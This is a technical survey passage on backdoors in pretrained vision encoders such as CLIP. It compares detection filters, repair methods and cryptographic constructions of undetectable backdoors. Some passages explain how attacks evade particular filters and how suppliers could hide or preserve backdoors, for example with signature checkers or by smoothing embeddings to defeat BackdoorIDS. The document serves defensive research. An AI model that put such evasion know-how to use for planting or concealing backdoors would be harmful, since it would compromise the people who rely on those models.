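Beatrix, the filter presented in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), flags an image if its features deviate from the pattern in clean images by more than a threshold. It measures this deviation using Gram matrices, which contain the product of every pair of features, including each feature with itself. For example, the features (2, 3) give the products 4, 6 and 9. These products can reveal an odd combination even when each feature has an ordinary value. Suppose two features are each often 1 in clean images, but at least one of them is always 0. If both are 1 in a new image, each looks normal separately, but their product is 1 instead of 0.

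Beatrix works well on BadEncoder. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, it flagged 493 of 499 triggered images and 22 of 502 clean ones. On DSBA, it again flagged 22 clean images but only 4 of 497 triggered ones, so it was more likely to flag a clean image than a triggered one. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy of 48.45% as close to random guessing, which understates the failure.

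INACTIVE, DRUPE and DSBA all evade Beatrix. DSBA does so with a loss term that gives triggered embeddings roughly the same distribution as clean ones. The term barely changed the attack success rate, which was 99.67% with it and 99.51% without it.

The weakness is hard to fix because a false embedding can look normal. If a triggered image of a horse has exactly the same embedding as an ordinary image of a truck, a filter can detect the error only by comparing the embedding with the image.

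### Rebuilding the picture

DeDe checks whether an image matches its embedding by using a decoder network, which the user trains to reconstruct ordinary images from the suspect encoder's embeddings. During use, the decoder receives each new image's embedding along with fragments of the image. If the image shows a horse but the embedding represents a truck, the reconstruction should differ greatly from the original. DeDe flags images with large reconstruction errors.

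In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeDe against several attacks. They assumed that the user has no access to the encoder's pretraining images and trained the decoder on STL10 photographs. DeDe flagged 89.01% of BadEncoder's triggered images, but also 18.50% of clean ones. On BadVision, the attack on vision-language models, it flagged 7% of triggered images and 29.68% of clean ones, so flagging an image made it more likely to be clean. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the test photographs, which are more complex and so harder to reconstruct. When the decoder reconstructs every image badly, large errors can't be used to identify false embeddings.

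DeDe did even worse against Poison-then-Hide. Jin and colleagues found that it rejected 79% to 89% of clean images, so it appeared to stop the attack only because it rejected nearly everything. It ranked triggered images as more suspicious than clean ones at a rate close to chance, so a different threshold would not have helped. Poison-then-Hide may be hard for DeDe to detect because it does not match triggered embeddings to the embedding of another picture, so they might still contain enough of the original scene for the decoder to reconstruct it.

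In the experiments for *The Platonic Defense*, DeDe again lowered the ASR but also removed most of the clean accuracy. All three tests come from researchers presenting other work, who may not have set DeDe up as well as its designers would. But DeDe had the same problem in each test, and a user who downloads an encoder is also unlikely to have images that closely match its pretraining data.

### Masking the picture step by step

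Huang and colleagues' filter, BackdoorIDS, needs no training and no other images. It relies on their observation that an encoder with an active backdoor responds almost entirely to the trigger. If the user gradually covers a triggered picture, the embedding barely changes until enough of the trigger is covered to switch off the backdoor. The embedding then jumps to something close to the picture's true content. The embedding of a clean picture changes more evenly.

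The filter divides the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and covers them one at a time in random order. It stops when three quarters are covered, because beyond that point even clean pictures lose so much information that their embeddings jump. It then measures the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings, multiplies it by a constant s, and uses the result as the radius for the DBSCAN clustering algorithm. DBSCAN puts embeddings in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them. The filter flags the picture if there is more than one cluster.

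Suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered picture are 0.001 apart on average. With s at 50, the value used for CLIP, the radius is 50 × 0.001, or 0.05. If the embedding jumps by 0.5 when the trigger fails, the embeddings before and after the jump form separate clusters. For a clean picture, the first five might be 0.01 apart, which gives a radius of 0.5, and no later step is likely to be that large.

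The table shows the shares of triggered and clean images that each filter flagged in Huang and colleagues' tests. BadCLIP here is the version that poisons image-text pairs.

| Attack | DeDe, triggered | DeDe, clean | BackdoorIDS, triggered | BackdoorIDS, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 89.01% | 18.50% | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| DRUPE | 69.94% | 20.94% | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 70.20% | 25.26% | 93.08% | 28.38% |
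| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 55.12% | 27.97% | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | 7.00% | 29.68% | 97.00% | 23.78% |

BackdoorIDS catches most triggered images, including BadVision's, whose faint trigger covers the whole picture. Its detection rate is lower for DRUPE, but about half of the triggered images it missed there were harmless. The missed images fooled the classifier 48.98% of the time, compared with 89.51% for those it caught.

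False alarms are a serious problem. A clinic that processes 1,000 clean scans a day would have about 170 to 280 of them flagged at these rates. Staff could review the flagged scans, but a trigger like INACTIVE's would be nearly invisible to them. If every flagged image counts as an error, BackdoorIDS lowers accuracy on clean images from 79.11% to 65.69% in the BadEncoder test, and lowers the ASR from 99.48% to 4.53%. In the DRUPE test, Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 74.99% to 55.95%, although their counts of flagged and unflagged images imply that it fell to about 64%.

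A user can reduce false alarms by raising s, which at first loses few detections, or by using more than five embeddings to set the radius. Huang and colleagues report that using more embeddings can bring the false-alarm rate close to zero while still catching more triggered images than older filters, so their default settings may not be the best. The filter stopped working on BadCLIP with ViT-B/32 when they compressed the images to a JPEG quality below 40. An attacker whose trigger survives heavy compression could exploit this.

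None of the four attacks in the main tests of BackdoorIDS was designed to evade it, and neither INACTIVE nor DSBA was among them. INACTIVE evades STRIP, an older filter that overlays other pictures on the image and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. The overlay destroys the trigger, so the predictions change as they would for a clean image. If covering a few patches also destroyed the trigger, the first five embeddings would be far apart, the radius would be large, and BackdoorIDS might find a single cluster. But INACTIVE's trigger survives several kinds of noise, so only a direct test would show whether it evades BackdoorIDS.

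### Repairing the suspicious region

Rejecting an image is a poor solution when the user needs an answer. Some defences instead try to clean every image, for example by adding noise and having an image generator remove it. Huang and colleagues found that one such defence, SampDetox, lowered BadEncoder's attack success rate to 11.38% but left BadVision's at 44%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, repair only the part of the picture that seems to contain the trigger. Their filter, CLIPGuard, covers each cell of a coarse grid in turn and measures how far the embedding moves. It then uses a segmentation model to outline the objects or patches in the most sensitive cells, and fills in each one with plausible background. Each region s gets the score

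score(s) = α · (change in the embedding) + β · (average fall in similarity to the best-matching captions)

where α and β are constants. If filling in a region moves the embedding a long way and makes the picture match its predicted captions less well, the filter treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repaired version. It also remembers the embeddings of earlier triggers so that it can recognise them if they return.

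The tests used a CLIP encoder that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had fine-tuned on data with 10% poisoned images. CLIPGuard lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on STL10 from 98.41% to 3.22% for four older types of trigger, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 90.04% to 83.95%. For BadCLIP and two other newer attacks, the average ASR fell from 96.64% to 3.49%. Checking an STL10 image took 0.16 seconds, and checking a larger image took 0.95 seconds.

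Results on the larger images are harder to interpret because the poisoned fine-tuning had probably damaged the encoder badly. Clean accuracy was only about 58% even before the filter on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes chosen because they are easy to tell apart, while the largest CLIP reaches 76.2% on all thousand ImageNet classes. A supplier who wanted people to use the encoder would have to preserve more of its accuracy, and the filter might perform differently on an encoder backdoored that way.

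The filter can also mistake the subject of a clean picture for a trigger. In a photograph of a dog, filling in the dog moves the embedding and makes the picture match the caption "a photo of a dog" less well. This may explain part of the six-point loss of accuracy on STL10. The threshold for choosing sensitive cells also depends on the dataset, so a user would need some way to choose it, even though Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say that the filter needs no clean validation images.

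CLIPGuard's evaluation did not include BadEncoder, but CLIPGuard would probably work on it because BadEncoder's trigger is a white square similar to the patches that CLIPGuard removed successfully. The triggers in INACTIVE, DSBA and BadVision would be much harder to remove because they cover the whole image and leave no single region to repair.

### Asking other encoders

The Platonic Defense compares a suspect encoder with encoders that the user trusts. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained independently learn similar representations of the world. Chen and colleagues compared eight trained models and found that they largely agreed about which images were similar. Untrained networks with the same designs showed almost none of this agreement, so it comes from training. If a suspect encoder represents an image as similar to trucks while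 two trusted ones represent it as similar to horses, the suspect encoder is probably responding to a trigger.

The encoders' embeddings have different lengths and mean different things, so the user cannot compare them directly. Chen and colleagues train a network to compare them. It learns to give a low score, called the energy, when the suspect encoder's embedding and the trusted encoders' embeddings come from the same clean image, and a high score when the suspect embedding comes from a different image. This training requires neither labels nor triggered images. During use, a high energy raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the difference in energy grows with the information the encoders share.

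A related network repairs embeddings. It has learned to remove noise from the suspect encoder's embeddings, using the trusted ones as a guide, and it treats the attacker's false embedding as a noisy version of the true one. The output is the kind of embedding the suspect encoder would normally produce, so the user's classifier can still process it.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a DINO encoder with seven backdoors, including BadEncoder and DRUPE, using DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 as the trusted encoders. Repairing the embeddings lowered the average ASR from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 0.60% to 66.49%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.47%. With two attacks on CLIP, the average ASR was 0%, and zero-shot accuracy was 64.03% on clean images and 54.80% on triggered ones. No other filter discussed here combines such a low ASR with so little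 harm to clean images.

But a user who has DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 could use one of them instead of the suspect encoder. In the main test this would have been the sensible choice, since DINOv2 is the successor to the suspect encoder, DINO. The filter also requires the user to run three encoders on every image, plus a comparison network with 12 layers of width 1,536. Twelve standard transformer layers of that width contain about 340 million weights, roughly four times as many as DINO. The main results do not include a classifier built on the trusted encoders alone, which is the comparison such a user would most need.

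A user may still want to keep the suspect encoder if they built a large system on it, such as a vision-language model, before learning that the supplier was untrustworthy. Replacing the encoder would mean retraining the rest of the system, whereas the repaired embeddings work with the existing one. The filter could protect the system until the user can replace the encoder.

The suspect encoder may also be better than the trusted encoders at a specialised task, such as reading X-rays. Comparing them is then less reliable, because a mismatch may come from the trusted encoders' poorer representation of the images rather than from a trigger. Training the comparison network on the user's own X-rays could help it learn how the encoders normally differ. Chen and colleagues trained it on ordinary photographs and captioned web images, so their results don't show whether this would work.

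Nor is it enough for most of the trusted encoders to be clean. In a further test with four of them, the repaired embeddings gave an accuracy of 62.5% and an ASR of 0%. Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker influence over some of the trusted encoders:

| Encoders under the attacker's influence | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
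| SigLIP 2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The network evidently relied on SigLIP 2 much more than on the others, since losing it did more damage than losing DINOv2 and AIMv2 together. The number of clean encoders therefore matters less than which ones they are. An attacker may not need to alter a trusted encoder, because TransTroj and BadVision use triggers optimised on a clean encoder, and such a trigger might also work on a similar trusted encoder. Chen and colleagues did not test either attack.

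### Filtering through an encoder service

Customers of an encoder service receive only embeddings. This rules out methods such as Grad-CAM, which maps the pixels that most affected a prediction by following gradients back through the encoder. It does not rule out any of the five filters above, at least in principle:

| Filter | What the user needs besides image embeddings | Embeddings requested per image |
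|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | Clean images that show what is normal | 1 |
| DeDe | Images for training the decoder | 1 |
| BackdoorIDS | Nothing | About 190 |
| CLIPGuard | Text embeddings, a segmentation model and a way to fill in regions | At least 65 with an 8 by 8 grid |
| Platonic Defense | Trusted encoders and clean images for training | 1 |

DeDe and the Platonic Defense treat the suspect encoder's embeddings as fixed inputs, so a user can train either defense without access to the encoder's weights. If the encoder is offered through a paid service, the user has to pay only once to embed the training images. CLIPGuard also needs caption embeddings from the matching text encoder, which a service that embeds only images would not provide.

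BackdoorIDS takes the least preparation but could multiply the bill for each image by nearly 200. This matters less for users with their own hardware. On one GPU, Huang and colleagues needed 0.03 seconds per image for a small encoder and 0.2 seconds for CLIP. For LLaVA-1.5, BackdoorIDS added 3.2 seconds to the 9.9 seconds the model took to answer.

The supplier of a service also sees every request. BackdoorIDS sends a series of increasingly masked copies of one image, which is easy to recognise. A dishonest supplier could return embeddings that change smoothly from one copy to the next, which would hide the jump that BackdoorIDS looks for. CLIPGuard's requests would be similarly easy to recognise. Beatrix, DeDe and the Platonic Defense send each image once, so the supplier could not easily distinguish their requests from ordinary use.

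## Removing a backdoor from an encoder

A repair changes the encoder's weights once, after which the user can run it without checking every image, as the filters in the previous section must. Some methods remove neurons, some train a new encoder to imitate the suspect one, and others search for a trigger and train the encoder to ignore it. All of them need access to the weights, so customers of an encoder service can't use them.

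### Pruning neurons that stay silent

Fine-pruning removes units that are nearly inactive on clean images, since these may respond only to the trigger. The user runs clean images through the network, measures each unit's average activation, switches off the least active units and retrains the rest.

In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested fine-pruning on encoders backdoored by BadEncoder, using 2,000 clean images. Over six combinations of encoder and task, it lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.67% to 20.99% and clean accuracy from 76.30% to 69.64%. Pruning added little, since fine-tuning alone on the same images gave an ASR of 17.54% and an accuracy of 68.17%.

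Both results are close to complete removal. In Jia and colleagues' original tests, clean encoders had an average ASR of 18.46% on the same six combinations, mostly because of high rates on house numbers. Below roughly that level, a lower ASR is not evidence of a better repair, and the methods differ mainly in how much they reduce accuracy. Fine-pruning failed in one case that the average doesn't show. With the encoder trained on CIFAR10, it left an ASR of 63.36% on house numbers, compared with 37.53% for a clean encoder.

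In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) write that pruning methods often fail to find the weights responsible for a backdoor, and that fine-tuning methods usually perform better. They still consider pruning worth developing because it is easier to interpret and works better when clean data are scarce.

### Distilling a fresh encoder

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A backdoor is normally inactive on clean images, so a student trained only on clean images might copy everything except the backdoor.

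In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024), from the same group, tested distillation on ResNet18 encoders pretrained with SimCLR on CIFAR10. The defender had 5% of the pretraining images, all clean, and two consumer graphics cards. The teacher was the backdoored encoder after a first attempt to clean it by fine-tuning, fine-pruning or one of two other methods. The student was either the original backdoored encoder, a network with random weights, or a "warmed-up" network, first trained from random weights on the clean images.

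These are the averages for BadEncoder over three tasks, with a fine-tuned teacher:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 75.92% | 99.17% |
| Fine-tuned teacher on its own | 68.03% | 21.60% |
| Student: backdoored encoder | 69.54% | 27.50% |
| Student: random weights | 70.22% | 17.48% |
| Student: warmed up | 68.81% | 15.27% |

Clean encoders averaged an ASR of 16.9% on these three tasks, so the two fresh students retained little or none of the backdoor. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the teacher. Distilling into a fresh network lowered ASR by another four to six points without reducing accuracy, but distilling back into the backdoored encoder gave worse results than using the fine-tuned teacher directly.

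Han and colleagues recommend the warmed-up student because the random one did very badly with some other teachers. For example, the random student's accuracy on traffic signs was 32.68% with a fine-pruned teacher. With the fine-tuned teacher, the two students' results are too close to show which is better without repeated runs.

They also compared six distillation losses and preferred one that matches attention maps, which show where in the image each layer responds most strongly. A simpler loss that matches features did almost as well, with an accuracy of 68.33% and an ASR of 15.94%.

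The table is a better guide than the paper's abstract, which reports a different fall in attack success rate, from 80.87% to 27.51%. The first figure averages BadEncoder with a weaker data-poisoning attack, while the second is for BadEncoder alone, with the backdoored encoder as the student.

Distillation was less effective in some further tests. With a trigger of 15 by 15 pixels, over a fifth of the picture, the ASR on STL10 was still 36.27% after distillation. Distillation lowered DRUPE's ASR from 76.68% to 11.37%, but BLTO's only from 52.45% to 40.95%. BLTO optimises its trigger together with the embeddings, and Han and colleagues suggest that it mixes the backdoor with features the encoder needs for ordinary images, so the student copies both.

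### MIMIC: choosing what to distil

A student encoder trained from random weights can still inherit a backdoor from its teacher. *Mutual Information* reports an attack success rate of 69.04% on traffic signs for a student trained this way, mainly to reproduce a backdoored encoder's embeddings of clean images. Its method, MIMIC, therefore also controls how strongly the student imitates each of the teacher's layers.

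The mutual information between two quantities X and Z is

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Z) is what remains once Z is known. For each layer l, MIMIC trains a small network to estimate the mutual information m_l between that layer's output and the final embedding, using clean images. The layer then gets the weight

β_l = α0 + α1 · (m_l − mean of m) / (standard deviation of m)

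where α0 and α1 are constants. The student minimises a loss with three parts: the distance between its embeddings and the suspect encoder's, the usual contrastive loss, and the differences between the two networks' attention maps, with layer l counted β_l times. Layers that share more information with the embedding therefore count for more.

Han and colleagues justify this with a theorem that mutual information with the embedding can only rise from one layer to the next. They conclude that the useful features are mostly in the last layer. But the theorem follows from the order of the layers and applies equally to triggered images, so it cannot separate useful features from malicious ones. In their measurements, mutual information rose through the layers for clean images and stayed near zero for triggered ones. BadEncoder would produce this pattern anyway, because it gives all triggered images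 nearly the same embedding. That leaves hardly any uncertainty about the embedding, and mutual information cannot exceed that uncertainty. An attack like DRUPE, which spreads these embeddings out, might not produce the same pattern.

MIMIC nevertheless worked well on BadEncoder. It lowered the average ASR to 8.14% and raised average accuracy slightly, from 76.30% to 76.77%. The gain came from house numbers; on the other four combinations, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. MIMIC also lowered the ASR when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. An attack designed to evade MIMIC reached an ASR of only 33.29% before the repair and 11.88% afterward.

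A user who cannot tell whether an encoder is backdoored also needs to know how a repair affects a clean one. The paper reports accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% on three tasks after applying MIMIC to clean encoders. These figures are weak evidence because they all match the paper's results for backdoored encoders to the second decimal, which would be very unlikely if the runs were separate.

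### Training against a reconstructed trigger

If a search can find a pattern that activates the backdoor, the user can train the encoder to ignore that pattern. To remove the backdoor this way, the pattern has to resemble the real trigger more closely than it does for detection. DECREE reliably detects BadEncoder using the patterns it finds, but when Han and colleagues trained encoders to ignore those patterns, the average attack success rate was still 78.10%.

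*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) searches more thoroughly. It sorts unlabelled images into clusters, which take the place of classes. For each cluster, it looks for both a small patch and a faint pattern that give other images embeddings like those in the cluster. It flags the encoder if one of these is unusually small or faint, using the same anomaly index as Neural Cleanse.

For the repair, SSL-Cleanse keeps the suspect encoder f fixed and trains a copy f′. It makes two altered views of each image, x₁ and x₂, and adds a reconstructed trigger t to the second view half of the time. In those cases, the loss is

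−s(f(x₁), f′(x₂ ⊕ t))

where s is cosine similarity. The copy therefore learns to give the triggered view the embedding that the original gives the clean one. In the other half, x₂ has no trigger, which helps to preserve normal behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on two data-poisoning attacks, Saha and colleagues' patch and a faint pattern called CTRL. The repair lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from between 32% and 82% to below 2% in all 12 settings, and accuracy fell by about 1.2 points on average. After the repair, the ASR averaged 1.2% on CIFAR10 and 0.3% on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The paper's abstract reports the ImageNet-100 figure. With 10% of ImageNet-100's training images, the search took about 20 minutes and the repair about 7.

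The repair depends on the search, which missed 61 of 300 backdoored encoders on ImageNet-100 and flagged 46 of 300 clean ones. The tests do not include BadEncoder or any other attack in which a supplier edits the weights.

Two newer methods use labels. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026) describes MARTINI, which reconstructs triggered images, including ones whose trigger varies with the picture, and retrains the model on them with their correct labels. The scanner CLIP-Inspector can also retrain a model this way, using the patterns it finds. In Jindal and colleagues' tests on prompt-tuned models, a few steps of this retraining reduced the ASR to below 10% and changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

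### Backdoors that return after repair

Jin and colleagues tried several of these repairs on Poison-then-Hide, whose backdoor activates when the user fine-tunes the encoder. They measured the ASR after each repair and again after further training on clean images. The task had 45 classes of aerial scenes, so guessing would give an ASR of about 2%. Without any repair, the ASR after fine-tuning was 87.05%.

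| Repair | Model repaired | ASR after repair | ASR after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Released encoder | 0.16% | 60.46% ± 15.12 |
| Fine-pruning | User's fine-tuned model | 20.13% | 47.63% ± 8.74 |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Released encoder | 0.33% | 19.93% ± 11.20 |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Released encoder | 3.80% | 47.49% ± 25.24 |
| MIMIC, clean reference | User's fine-tuned model | 0.33% | 6.70% ± 5.48 |
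| MIMIC, pruned reference | User's fine-tuned model | 2.89% | 25.06% ± 17.53 |
| MARTINI | Poisoned encoder | 99.85% | 81.50% ± 3.20 |
| CLIP-Inspector | CLIP | 2.15% | Not reported |

Pruning the user's model switched off a fifth of the channels in each convolutional layer of its later blocks. Accuracy fell from 92.87% to 61.69%, a loss few users would accept. Retraining restored accuracy to 92.38% but also raised the attack success rate from 20.13% to 47.63%. The rate may have been low before retraining partly because pruning had damaged the model's general ability to recognise the target class.

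The low figures for the released encoder are even weaker evidence that the repair worked. Its backdoor was already dormant before any repair, so the first measurement could not have revealed a failed repair.

The MIMIC results need careful interpretation because Jin and colleagues changed the method. The original trains a fresh student on the suspect encoder, whereas theirs uses a reference encoder to clean the backdoored one. With a clean reference, the ASR on the user's model was 6.70%, and the confidence interval includes the rate expected from guessing, so the repair may have removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. But a user who has a clean reference encoder could use that encoder instead. A pruned reference removes this requirement, but the ASR was then 25% or 47%.

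Some of these later figures may not come from the backdoor. As with TransTroj, the optimised trigger might partly fool even a model without one, and the repair experiments do not test for this.

MARTINI lowered accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% but left the attack success rate (ASR) above 99%, so it did not suppress the backdoor even temporarily. Only the later fine-tuning reduced the ASR, to 81.50%. Jin and colleagues describe the starting point as a fine-tuned model, but its accuracy and ASR are identical to those of the poisoned encoder before the hiding stage, a version no user would receive.

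CLIP-Inspector was the exception, and its repair also left the CLIP models' accuracy almost unchanged at 95.07%. This is the best repair result against Poison-then-Hide, but without a second measurement we don't know whether the repair would last.

Researchers should therefore retest a repaired encoder after the kind of training that users will do. The original papers on distillation, MIMIC and SSL-Cleanse report no such test, so their results mainly support using the repaired encoder frozen. Retesting matters less for BadEncoder, which fine-tuning usually weakens anyway. Pruning a model or quantising it (storing its weights with less precision) can also activate some dormant backdoors, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*.

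Users cannot make these measurements because they do not know the trigger, so they have to rely on published tests of attacks that may differ from the one in their encoder.

### Repairing or replacing an encoder

The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Clean images in the tests | Labels | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 2,000 | Only if the user retrains on a labelled task | Little computation |
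| Distillation | 2,500 | No | Training a second encoder |
| MIMIC | 2,000 | No | Training a second encoder and the estimators |
| SSL-Cleanse | About 12,700 for ImageNet-100 | No | A successful search for the trigger |
| MARTINI | Varies | Yes | A successful search for the trigger |
| CLIP-Inspector | 1,000 for the search | For the repair | A CLIP-style model and a list of possible targets |

Repair takes far less computation than pretraining, but most users can avoid both by downloading another encoder from its original trainer. This takes minutes, needs no clean images and doesn't reduce accuracy unless the replacement is worse.

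The data requirements may also grow with the encoder. Distillation and MIMIC used 4% or 5% of the pretraining images, which for CIFAR10 is a couple of thousand small images. For CLIP, 5% would be 20 million image-text pairs. Perhaps a much smaller share would be enough, but a student with random weights has to learn all of a large encoder's features from the user's images. Neither paper tests this on a large encoder.

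Repair, like the Platonic Defense, makes more sense when the encoder is specialised and has no trustworthy equivalent, or when the user has already built a system on it. However, the distillation tests trained new classifiers after the repair, so they do not show whether an existing classifier or language model would still work with the repaired encoder. If the user has to retrain the rest of the system anyway, replacing the encoder is usually safer.

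## Mathematical results on detection

DECREE detected BadEncoder but not DRUPE, and a scanner that detects DRUPE may miss later attacks. A proof could end this cycle of new attacks and new scanners by showing that no scanner can find a certain backdoor, or that no trigger can defeat a certain defence. Both kinds of proof exist, but most apply to models much simpler than the encoders people download.

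### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

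The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version. A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs, like a customer of an encoder service. A white-box auditor also has the weights, like someone who downloads an encoder. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that hiding a backdoor from the white-box auditor is harder, because that auditor can run every black-box test and others too.

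### Hiding a backdoor behind a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues use this to backdoor any classifier:

1. The attacker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as space for a signature. In a picture, the signature could occupy the lowest bit of some colour values, where nobody would see it.
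2. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network, which runs alongside the original classifier.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the network gives the original classifier's answer. If it is valid, the network gives the attacker's answer.

An auditor would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered network differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The proof covers classifiers, but the same design should work for an encoder that outputs a truck's embedding whenever its input contains a valid signature.

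Having the weights doesn't help an auditor find a working trigger, so a search like DECREE's would fail. But the auditor could see the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, so the backdoor suits an encoder offered as a service better than one offered for download. Observers can't reuse a trigger they see, because a signature for one picture doesn't work on another, whereas anyone who sees BadEncoder's white square can paste it onto a new picture.

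Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network has enough redundancy that a small change to any single weight doesn't change its output, so every gradient is zero. A user would notice if a whole encoder never improved in training, but most natural versions of the signature checker already have zero gradients without this rewriting.

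The trigger is more fragile than the weights. Resizing or compressing a picture changes its lowest bits, which would normally invalidate the signature. Error-correcting codes can make the backdoor tolerate some noise, but this requires a larger change to the picture.

### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

The white-box result in the same paper applies to random Fourier features, an older method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

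Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where training sets only the weights wᵢ. The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding the secret key to x then shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

An attacker can plant a backdoor while running the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data, by tampering only with the random numbers. Detecting the change in their distribution would require solving a problem at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie modern cryptography. But the backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone with an original input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to find the key.

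This backdoor is undetectable, but it gives the attacker no advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial inputs for the model than the attacker's.

### Attempts to reach deep networks

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a general network could be hidden from someone who has its weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) showed that it could, if honest suppliers also obfuscated their networks. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but reveals as little as possible about how it works. The method converts the network into a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back. This requires indistinguishability obfuscation,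 a cryptographic tool that is still far too slow for practical use. The proof also does not cover encoders released as ordinary weights, among which an obfuscated one would stand out.

Sparse Backdoor, which Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) present in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, applies to ResNets and vision transformers. It adds two things to selected columns of weights: random noise in all directions and a further change along one secret direction with few non-zero entries. A column w becomes

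w + η + ξs

where η is the noise, s is the secret direction and ξ is a random number. The clean model for comparison has w + η. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as detecting a hidden sparse direction in random data, a problem called sparse PCA that researchers believe has no efficient solution at these settings.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. On traffic signs, it averaged 60.8% for ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 28.7 points over ten runs.

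The experiments also show that an asymptotic theorem may be a poor guide to networks of ordinary size. On CIFAR-10, the noise-only ResNet-18 had an average clean accuracy of 86.8% (standard deviation 0.6 points), and the backdoored one had 78.3% (4.3 points), so an auditor with labelled pictures could usually distinguish them by measuring accuracy. According to the theorem, such tests become useless as the layers grow wider, but these layers were evidently not wide enough. The backdoor was much better hidden in the vision transformer, which lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy.

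Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the comparison model is artificial, because no ordinary training process adds this noise. Choudhary and colleagues answer that any sound detector must accept the noisy model, because its outputs are practically the same as the clean model's. That is a fair reply if the goal is to detect backdoors in general, but a hub could still reject every model whose weights contain unexplained noise. Eggen and colleagues' own attack adds no noise, but they conjecture, and do not prove, that it is undetectable.

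A more basic limit for users of encoders is that both attacks alter only the classifier on top of the encoder. Someone who downloads just the encoder and trains a new classifier never receives the altered weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues do put a backdoor where it would affect embeddings. Their network begins with a random matrix A that shrinks the input from n numbers to m and never changes during training. The attacker first picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

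A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so x and x + z get nearly the same embedding. Honest random matrices have such vectors too, but nobody can find them efficiently. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power, who could find one, would therefore learn little about whether the supplier had planted it. The auditor's possible advantage shrinks roughly as √(m/n). For a 224-by-224 colour picture, n is 150,528, and if m were 1,000, this would be about 0.08, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

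This guarantee is strong, but it covers a different kind of backdoor from BadEncoder's. The backdoor it covers makes two inputs match, but doesn't let the attacker give an image of a horse the embedding of a truck. The proof also doesn't apply to SimCLR and CLIP, because they train their first layer.

| Construction | What the auditor sees | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Outputs only | Any classifier |
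| Random Fourier features | Outputs and weights | One hidden layer with random, fixed weights |
| Obfuscation | Outputs and weights | Any classifier, if honest ones are obfuscated too |
| Sparse Backdoor | Outputs and weights | Classifier layers on top of an unaltered encoder |
| Random first layer | Outputs and weights | Deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed |

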